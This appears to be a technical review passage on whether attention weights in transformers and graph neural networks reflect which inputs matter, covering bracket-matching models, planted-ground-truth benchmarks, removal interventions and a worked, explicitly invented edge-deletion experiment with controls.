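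In the string "( [ ]", the next closing bracket must be ")" because only "(" is still open. Earlier researchers found attention heads that pick out the last unclosed bracket, but a two-layer transformer can predict the correct closing bracket without such a head.

Suppose the first layer has identified the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer can then use opposite value vectors for the two halves of a pair, $b$ for "[" and $-b$ for "]", and a vector $c$ at right angles to them for "(". The start marker has a zero vector. With equal weights on the start marker and these three brackets, the weighted sum is $(c + b - b)/4 = c/4$. A normalisation step rescales this to a fixed length, and a feed-forward network can then detect that "(" is still open.

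The pair also cancels if one bracket has a larger weight and the other a proportionally longer vector. The table shows two models built this way, with invented weights. The last row uses Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution formula, which accounts for the length and direction of the value vectors.

| | Start marker | ( | [ | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted importance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights, model A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
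| Value vectors, model A | 0 | $c$ | $b$ | $-b$ |
| Weights, model B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Value vectors, model B | 0 | $c$ | $b$ | $-8b$ |
| Contribution, both models | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

After normalisation, both models pass on the same vector, so they make the same prediction. But in model B, the only bracket that matters has a weight of 0.05 and an irrelevant one has 0.80. Multiplying weight by vector length doesn't help, because it ignores direction. "[" and "]" would both score 0.80 (if $b$ and $c$ have length 1), even though their weighted vectors point in opposite directions and cancel.

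Contributions don't always match importance either. In "[ ( [ ]", two brackets are still open, and only "(" determines the next closing bracket. Yet if the two have equal weights and vectors of equal length, each contributes 50%. The feed-forward network then has to determine which bracket matters after attention.

Wen and colleagues prove that a model must cancel closed pairs to be right at every length, if its first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. If each closed pair left even a small remainder, the remainders would add up as more pairs were inserted, until normalisation nearly erased the brackets that are still open. Cancellation requires that the ratio between a pair's two weights not depend on which bracket is attending, but the weights are otherwise largely unconstrained. If the model only has to handle strings up to some length, each pair can leave a small remainder,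 whose allowed size is inversely proportional to that length.

Equal attention weights in both layers are enough. The first layer can find the depth by averaging, since depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, counted relative to the single start marker. Wen and colleagues also trained models with all attention weights held equal, and these models were more than 99% accurate.

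### What training chose

Wen and colleagues tested whether training produces the uninformative weights that a proof shows can work. They trained small models, with two layers and one head, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, using two bracket types and nesting them at most four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy in predicting closing brackets, but most of their attention patterns didn't single out the last open bracket.

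The attention patterns also depended on the random starting values. The distance between two runs was the sum of the squared differences between their weights at each pair of positions. Over 40 runs, the average distance for one string of 16 brackets was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random.

This comparison makes the runs look a little more alike than random patterns, but runs can also differ by more than the random baseline. Random patterns spread their weight over many tokens, so two of them are never very far apart, while two runs that concentrate on different tokens can be. In a slightly different architecture, where the random baseline was 3.3, the second layers of two-layer models differed by 7 to 9 between runs, and the third layers of three-layer models by about 25. Only the first layers agreed, because their weights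 were nearly equal in every run.

Runs agree much better when the rest of the model has less freedom. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the difference between runs fell from about 2.2 to 0.24.

Even a clear attention pattern can be misleading. A one-layer model trained to copy its input was over 90% accurate, even though its attention appeared to fall only on closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. Transformers add each layer's input to its output, so information about a token can reach the model's output without passing through attention.

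### Why the two results are compatible

In the simplified model of Nichani and colleagues, the value vectors are fixed and simply carry the tokens. Nothing can cancel, and attention is the only route by which a parent's token can reach its child. Equal weights would fail, because neighbouring positions would receive almost the same average and the second layer couldn't tell which token belonged with which. The bracket models can learn their own value vectors and have feed-forward layers to interpret the sum. Since that sum can contain everything they need, they don't have to select a token. (Pandey and colleagues' mosaic classifiers had the same option when they could learn from the plain average.)

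Nichani and colleagues prove where training leads from one particular starting point, while Wen and colleagues prove which solutions exist. The two results are compatible, because a task can have many solutions and training under restrictive conditions can still find the readable one.

Large language models are closer to the bracket models, with learned value vectors and large feed-forward layers. Wen and colleagues point out that extra width and depth can only add to the possible solutions. This is a reason to be cautious about attention weights in such models, but it doesn't establish what the weights do in practice.

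### Removing tokens from large models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that contributions ranked tokens better than raw attention did in large models, but they tested this only by removing tokens, without planted ground truth. Their main test counts a ranking as better if deleting its top tokens does more damage to the model's predictions. On three multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy for longer when they deleted the tokens with the smallest contributions than when they deleted those with the smallest attention weights.

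They also measured how far the two rankings differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight explains only 5.5% of the variation in contributions across all tokens, and 45% if the first token is left out. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector raises the second figure to 58%, and multiplying it by the direction instead raises it to 83%. The first token receives 71% of the attention but makes only 14% of the contribution. (The paper gives exactly the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter model they are 63% and 24%.)

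The main deletion test spared the first token and others like it. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed those tokens to be removed, deleting the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. By the study's own criterion, this is a success for raw attention, because it ranked highest the tokens the models depended on most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count the result as a failure because these tokens have no meaning.

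Both readings are defensible because they concern different kinds of importance. Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero also made predictions steadily worse, so the model does use that token, even though the token's importance doesn't reflect the content of the text. A removal test can't show whether a ranking finds the relevant content unless someone knows which content is relevant.

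### Prompts with a known relevant passage

Researchers can't easily retrain a large model on planted data, but they can control which part of its prompt matters. They usually do this with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide one relevant statement in a long irrelevant text and ask a question that only this statement answers. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) uses statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". If the text contains no other codes, a model has almost no chance of guessing the number, so a correct answer shows that it used the planted statement. Few of the tests with purpose-trained models show so directly that the model used the input designed to be important.

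Some attention heads give their largest weight to the needle, the statement planted in the document. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) counted these heads in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The count didn't drop when the needle was in the middle of the document, where language models often overlook information.

According to *DySCO* (2026), fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the token that the model is generating. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes detecting them by scoring how much of the needle (the planted text) each head retrieves as the model copies out the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning rather than by copying. If 50 heads out of 1,000 each put half their weight on the needle and the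 others put none there, the average over all heads is only 0.025. Someone who looked only at that average could easily conclude that attention had missed the needle.

Researchers therefore often use the ground truth to choose which heads to study. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* takes the eight heads that attend most to the planted statement in a short text, then follows the same heads as the text gets longer or includes more similar statements. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selects 16 heads using 1,000 questions with known relevant passages, then uses their attention weights to rank passages for other questions. Choosing heads this way is sensible for building a search tool, but it supports a narrower claim than "attention shows what matters", because people who inspect a model's attention weights usually have no ground truth for choosing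 the heads.

Two tests with planted evidence average attention over layers instead, and the results of both depend on the model. *LongCrafter* (2026) puts the relevant document in one of five positions among 20 documents and measures the share of attention it receives across all layers and heads. At all five positions, models trained on the paper's own data gave the relevant document more attention than models trained on other data. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) inserts evidence into distracting text and compares the attention each receives. In models with 7 billion parameters, the contrast in attention between the evidence and the distracting text depended on how the model computed its attention scores.

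The wording of the question also matters, because a question about "the river" shares a word with the planted statement, and a head can find the statement by matching words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) asked about items without repeating any of their content words. Models answered correctly at least nine times in ten when the item was a thousand tokens back, but almost never when it was 32,000 tokens back. The paper measured answers, not attention weights, but its results suggest an ordinary needle test is an easy case.

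In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and changed the question, so that the same words were relevant in one prompt and irrelevant in another. This rules out the possibility that a passage stands out merely because it is unusual. They measured key vectors, which help determine the attention scores, and found the largest shifts in the middle and later layers of Qwen3 models. They didn't compare the attention weights themselves.

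A model can attend to the relevant passage and still answer incorrectly. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), a speaker states a false claim and then asks a question about it, so the position of the claim is known. All ten models gave the claim a larger share of attention when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

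*OmniTrace* (2026) compares attention with evidence that people marked in videos, so its ground truth is human judgement rather than planted importance. Crediting only the position with the largest weight produced an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52, which is chance level. Summing the weights within each second of video raised it to 0.60. A second of video covers hundreds of positions, so it can receive a lot of attention even if no single position has a large weight.

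## Controls that decide what a match or mismatch means

Whoever generates the data decides which inputs are relevant to the label, but a trained model may not use the same ones. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant by design. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly showed this would have scored lower for leaving out the centre.

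When an explanation disagrees with the planted ground truth, either the explanation or the model may be at fault, and the score alone doesn't show which. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this the blame problem. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, contains the same warning. A test of attention therefore needs controls that distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model.

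### Pitfalls in planted ground truth

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) examines how planted ground truth can mislead people who test explanations of graph neural networks. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises these pitfalls, all of which apply to attention weights too.

One is a default class that needs no evidence. Suppose each graph contains either a house or a cycle. A network can answer "house" unless it finds a cycle. Its score for "cycle" might be −2, plus 4 if a cycle is present, which gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. Deleting the house then changes nothing, so a faithful explanation can't point to it. (Pandey and colleagues' mosaic classifiers used the same shortcut when they recognised a class by elimination.)

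Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. The house in the BA-Shapes benchmark has six edges, forming a square with a triangle on top. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the square or the triangle alone predicts some of the labels nearly as well as the whole house. A network that relies only on the triangle uses three of the six planted edges. Weights of 1 on those three edges and 0 on all others would describe this network perfectly, but their AUROC against the six planted edges would be only 0.75.

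Trivial explanations have the opposite effect, because they score well without describing the model. In many synthetic graphs, as in the Infection data, ranking by closeness to the target recovers much of the planted pattern without using the model. The review cites a 2022 comparison in which simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them, almost always beat purpose-built explanation methods on the early synthetic datasets. The same can happen with time steps. If the last three of ten steps are the important ones, ranking later steps higher gives an AUROC of 1.

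The remaining pitfalls concern the model. A weak model hasn't learned the planted rule, so there is no reason to expect its attention weights to follow that rule. Other models have architectures unsuited to the rule. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, planted two identical house-shaped subgraphs in random networks and made the label depend on whether the houses were close together or far apart. Graph neural networks with two layers averaged 62% accuracy on this task, and those with five layers reached 100%. Two layers don't carry information far enough to compare distant houses, so the attention weights of a two-layer network would be little evidence about attention in general.

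Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid these problems. He, Mishne and colleagues (2025) reran two of them in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*. One is a version of the Infection data whose last class contains nodes five or more steps from any infected node. These nodes have no infection path for an explanation to identify, so the researchers exclude them from scoring.

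The other benchmark is about evidence that counts against a label. Each graph has ten red nodes, ten blue nodes and 1,980 grey ones, and the label shows whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. If a node has three red neighbours and one blue one, the blue neighbour matters because it brings the label closer to changing. GNNExplainer, a post-hoc method that learns which edges to keep, scored both blue and grey neighbours zero in such cases. Softmax weights could separate blue from grey, but they are always positive, so they can't separate blue from red. The ground truth for an attention test should therefore mark contrary evidence as important, because otherwise a large weight on the blue neighbour would count as an error.

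### A generator designed around the pitfalls

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a generator called ShapeGGen to avoid redundant evidence, weak models and trivial explanations. It works in four steps:

1. Start 1,200 small graphs from a house each, and grow them to about 11 nodes by attaching new nodes.
2. Connect the small graphs so that every node has one or two houses touching its immediate neighbourhood.
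3. Label each node by that number of houses.
4. Give each node 11 attributes, of which four are related to the label and seven are random.

The generator stores separate ground truth for nodes, edges and attributes. If several explanations are equally valid, the score is the best match with any of them:

$$\max_{M \in \zeta} \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}.$$

Here $P$ is the explanation under test and $\zeta$ is the set of valid explanations. This solves the problem of redundant evidence only if the researchers have included every valid explanation in $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ contains only the whole house, a network that relies only on the triangle still scores 0.5.

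The basic version also has some of the old problems. It has only two classes, so a network can predict "one house" unless it detects evidence of a second. It might also predict many labels from the four informative attributes without using the edges. The paper's written definition of the ground truth for a three-layer network includes every house node within three steps, but the label counts only houses that touch the immediate neighbourhood, so some ground-truth nodes are irrelevant to the label.

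Agarwal and colleagues also scored random explanations. For node attributes, the most faithful method they tested scored only 0.001 better than random.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues instead set every weight of the network by hand, so its computation is known exactly. The network takes an image with patches of several colours and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels.

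The building block is a detector for whole numbers. The expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is larger than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ leaves a unit that is active only when $x$ equals $N$. Three such units detect the red, green and blue values of one colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch is therefore relevant, and all of them are equally relevant.

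Many researchers use removal tests when they have no ground truth. Zhang and colleagues compared two such tests with a known ground truth, with and without added channels that react erratically to colours outside the design, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by the ground truth. For a test that gradually inserts pixels, the rank correlation with the ground-truth ranking was 0.42 without the erratic channels and 0.02 with them. For a test that deletes pixels, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Replacing part of an input can evidently change the output for reasons unrelated to that part's importance.

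The AttributionLab networks contain no attention, though Zhang and colleagues suggest adding it. A hand-built attention model could show that a way of reading the weights fails, as in the two bracket models that made the same predictions with very different weights. A serious limit is that it couldn't show whether training tends to put large weights on important inputs, because its builder would have chosen the weights.

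### Measuring importance in the trained model

A third response is to train the model without constraining what it learns, then measure which inputs it uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this in their September 2026 framework, which starts from a dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a body, beak, eye, feet, tail and wings, and the researchers measure how much the model uses a part by removing it. The training data also include birds with missing parts, which makes the erratic reactions seen in AttributionLab less of a worry.

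Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to time series by tracing each bird's outline and recording its distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. They then removed the wings from the picture, traced the new outline, and compared the classifier's outputs for the two series. The best of the five post-hoc explanations tested had an average AUROC of 0.71, using a variant that draws the unimportant points at random. Three others scored about 0.5.

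The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that this doesn't matter, because the intervention measures what the model does even when the model is wrong. That is correct if the goal is to find which inputs the model uses, but it wouldn't support a claim that the explanation finds what is relevant to the label.

The choice of intervention can also favour one method. For tables of numbers, the framework lowers one variable by one step out of a hundred and records the change in output. This is nearly the definition of a gradient, and the gradient method scored highest, with a similarity of 0.98 against 0.56 to 0.78 for the others. Removing whole variables might have favoured a different method. Removing parts one at a time also underestimates the importance of inputs that can replace each other, which is one reason Faber and colleagues preferred planted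 ground truth.

### What removing an edge means

Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two ways of removing a single edge from a graph. Deleting the edge makes the network recompute everything that depends on the edges, while suppressing the edge's message leaves all the other numbers unchanged.

Suppose a node has three neighbours whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and whose messages are 4, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is 2.5. If you delete the first edge, softmax redistributes its weight over the other two, which now have 0.6 and 0.4, and the sum is 1.0. If you instead set the first message to zero, the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the sum is 0.5. The edge's importance, measured as the drop in the sum, is therefore 1.5 when you delete the edge and 2.0 when you zero its message.

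Graph convolutional networks have the same ambiguity, because they scale each message by the number of edges. In a layer that averages over three neighbours, each message has a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, while suppressing two messages leaves it at 1/3. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions are identical in GIN, which adds the messages without scaling them. They used GIN as a control, and on nine datasets the largest difference between the interventions in its main output was below 0.00001.

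For the other networks, the same gradient-based method ranked the edges twice, once using deletion and once using suppression, and each ranking was tested both ways. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better in the test that matched its construction. So it makes little sense to call an edge ranking faithful without saying how the test removed the edges. Only 3 of the 11 used attention, all on molecules, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to attention in other graphs.

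The right intervention depends on the question. Suppression is closer to what an attention weight describes, which is how much of a message gets through. Deletion suits questions about the world, such as what the model would have predicted if two people had never met.

### Importance at the decision boundary

Akhavan Rahnama objects that even an accurate model can give variables a different importance from the one planted in the data. The example is a dataset of four clusters of points in a plane, where the generator sets which of the two coordinates matters in each cluster. In one cluster, the horizontal coordinate was irrelevant by design, but the nearest part of the trained network's decision boundary separated the classes by that coordinate, so moving a point sideways could change its predicted class.

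Importance can also vary between inputs even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a model adds up evidence from steps 3 and 7 and converts the sum to a probability. For one node, each step contributes 3, so the probability is 0.998, and removing step 3 lowers it to 0.953. For another node, step 3 contributes 3 and step 7 contributes −3, so the probability is 0.5, and removing step 3 lowers it to 0.047. Removing step 3 changes the probability ten times as much for the second node, although step 3 contributes the same amount to both sums.

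Measuring the change before the conversion to a probability removes this difference, because the loss is then 3 for both nodes. It doesn't help with the clusters, where the model has learned a different rule. Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanations on simple models such as logistic regression, whose contributions can be read off directly, but also points out that success there may not carry over to neural networks.

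How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Planted ground truth is the wrong standard for judging which change would alter a particular prediction. It is a reasonable standard for testing whether attention can find the informative snapshots in a graph, provided you check that the model uses them.

The two standards often agree in practice. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared them on two synthetic datasets and one molecular dataset, and found a high correlation. Explanation methods that better matched the known ground truth also tended to do better in tests that intervened on the model. This result is about how methods rank, though, and a method can do well on average while missing the planted edges in many individual graphs.

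### Nine controls for an attention test

No single method can fully determine what went wrong, but a set of controls can narrow down the possible causes. The table lists each control and the mistake it prevents.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | Attention missed the planted inputs (when the model never learned the task) |
| Unaltered data, compared at the same time steps | The alteration lowered a weight (when that step's weight is always low) |
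| A sham change that leaves relevance intact | The weights follow relevance (when they react to any alteration) |
| Several doses of the change | The weights track the amount of information (when they react only to extreme cases, or dropped once by luck) |
| Many training runs, with their spread | Training reliably produces this pattern (when it appeared in one lucky run) |
| Random weights and uniform weights | The match is better than chance, or the weights matter to the model (when neither is true) |
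| An untrained model | Training produced the pattern (when the architecture did) |
| A post-hoc attribution on the same model | The weights misdescribe the model (when the model ignores the planted input) |
| Retraining, compared with altering inputs only at test time | The model learned to rely less on an input (when its weights merely react to unusual values) |

Random weights show what score to expect by chance. Retraining with uniform weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, shows whether the model needs attention at all. For comparing explanation methods, *GInX-Eval* (2023) adds two reference points, a ranking that follows the planted ground truth exactly and one that inverts it. A removal test that doesn't clearly separate these two is of little use for comparing the rankings in between.

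Comparison with an untrained model is an easily forgotten control. Take a transformer that reads 20 tokens in order, where each position attends to itself and everything before it. If all attention scores are zero, the first token gets a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second position, 1/3 from the third, and so on, for an average of 0.18. The tenth token gets an average of only 0.07 from the positions that can see it. A signal planted in the first token would therefore get a large weight before any training. Random networks can also preserve some structure in the input, so a weight pattern that survives randomisation may still be meaningful, but it can't be attributed to training.

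Retraining on changed data shows what a model learns from that data, while changing inputs only at test time shows how a trained model uses them. Either method can mislead when used for the other purpose. Akhavan Rahnama objects to using retraining to explain an existing model because the retrained model may not resemble it.

### An edge-deletion experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model with one sigmoid gate per snapshot lowers its weights at steps where edges are missing, as in the GCN-SE tests. The graph has 2,000 nodes in four equal classes and ten snapshots, and the labels never change. In each snapshot, two nodes form an edge with probability 0.0074 if they share a class and 0.0042 if they don't, so a node has about 10 neighbours, of whom 37% share its class. The researcher gives the model the labels of 70% of the nodes, and deletes half the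 edges at steps 3, 8 and 9. (The design and all the results below are invented.)

The first job is to work out what the weights ought to do. An ideal observer would score each class $c$ for a node by

$$\sum_t n_{tc} \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $n_{tc}$ is the number of labelled neighbours from class $c$ at step $t$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the edge probabilities within and between classes. Random deletion halves both probabilities and leaves their ratio unchanged, so each surviving edge is as good as before. If the network adds up its neighbours' vectors, the thinned snapshot already contributes half as much, and the best attention weight doesn't change at all. If it averages them, as a graph convolutional network roughly does, the average is just as large but rests on half as many neighbours, so the best weight falls by about half.

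A researcher who used an adding network would see flat weights and might wrongly conclude that attention had failed. The network in this experiment averages instead, so its weights should fall.

The weights also need to be able to affect accuracy on the task. A rough calculation that treats the model as a weighted vote of labelled neighbours gives 91% accuracy on the unaltered graph. After the deletion, it gives 89% with the best weights and 87% with equal weights. The gain from good weights is small, so the experiment needs many runs.

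The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 20 graphs. Make five versions of each: unaltered, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the edges deleted at steps 3, 8 and 9, and a sham version. The sham deletes half the edges at those steps and draws the same number again with the original probabilities.
2. Train one model on each version, using the same random starting values for all five versions of a graph.
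3. Train another 20 models on the half-deleted versions with all weights fixed to be equal.
4. Record the weights of the models before and after training, and their accuracy on the 600 nodes without labels.
5. Feed the half-deleted graphs to the models trained on the unaltered ones, and record the weights again.

The last column of the table compares the gap between the two groups of steps with the gap in the unaltered version. For the untrained model, it uses the gap from the same model on the unaltered graph, where all the weights average 0.50.

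| Version | Mean weight, steps 3, 8 and 9 | Mean weight, other steps | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.68 | 0.71 | |
| Sham | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| 25% deleted | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 50% deleted | 0.51 | 0.73 | −0.19 |
| 75% deleted | 0.39 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| 50% deleted, untrained | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 50% deleted at test time only | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.02 |

The unaltered graph is needed even though all ten steps are equally informative, because the three steps happened to have slightly lower weights from the start. The sham change has almost no effect, so the weights don't simply react to altered edges. The weights fall further with each dose. The untrained model shows hardly any difference, so neither the architecture alone nor the gate's immediate reaction to a thinner snapshot explains the pattern.

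If the change at 50% has a standard deviation of 0.14 across the 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.26 to −0.12, and roughly 18 of the 20 runs should show a fall. The sample size is 20 runs, not 2,000 nodes, because all the nodes in one run share the same ten weights. Di Mauro and colleagues likewise treated ten training seeds as their independent observations, although they had tested many graphs per model.

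Chance is an implausible explanation, because a random ordering has only a 1 in 120 probability of putting the three altered steps in the last three places in a single run. If the models reach 88% with learned weights and 87% with equal weights, the learned weights improve performance slightly, though a one-point difference is only just detectable with 20 runs of 600 nodes.

Next comes the check on what the models use. In each model trained on a half-deleted graph, the researcher sets one snapshot's term in the weighted sum to zero, leaves the other weights alone, and records how much the score of the right class falls. This is suppression in Di Mauro and colleagues' sense. Deleting all the edges at that step would also make the gate recompute the other nine weights. There are four possible results:

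| Weight of a thinned step | Effect of removing it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Smaller | The weights match both the planted change and the model's use of the snapshot |
| Unchanged | Smaller | The model adapted in another way, for instance through shorter vectors, and the weights miss it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model didn't adapt, and the weights describe it correctly |
| Lower | Unchanged | Longer vectors made up for the lower weight, and the weights are misleading |

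Without this step, someone who saw unchanged weights couldn't tell a failure of attention from a model that had no need to adapt.

If the removal effects are smaller too, the experiment supports the claim that training lowers the weights of thinned snapshots in this kind of model. It also shows that the weights are a poor measure of how much information is missing, because at the 50% dose they fell by about a quarter relative to the other steps, when by the calculation they should have fallen by about half.

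One remaining alternative is that the gate learned to follow the number of edges. The researcher can test this by keeping 10 neighbours per node at the three steps and lowering the share of same-class neighbours from 37% to 33%, which halves the signal-to-noise ratio just as the deletion did. The best weight for an averaging network is then about 0.7 times that of the other steps. If the learned weights also fall in this test, the number of edges can't be the reason.
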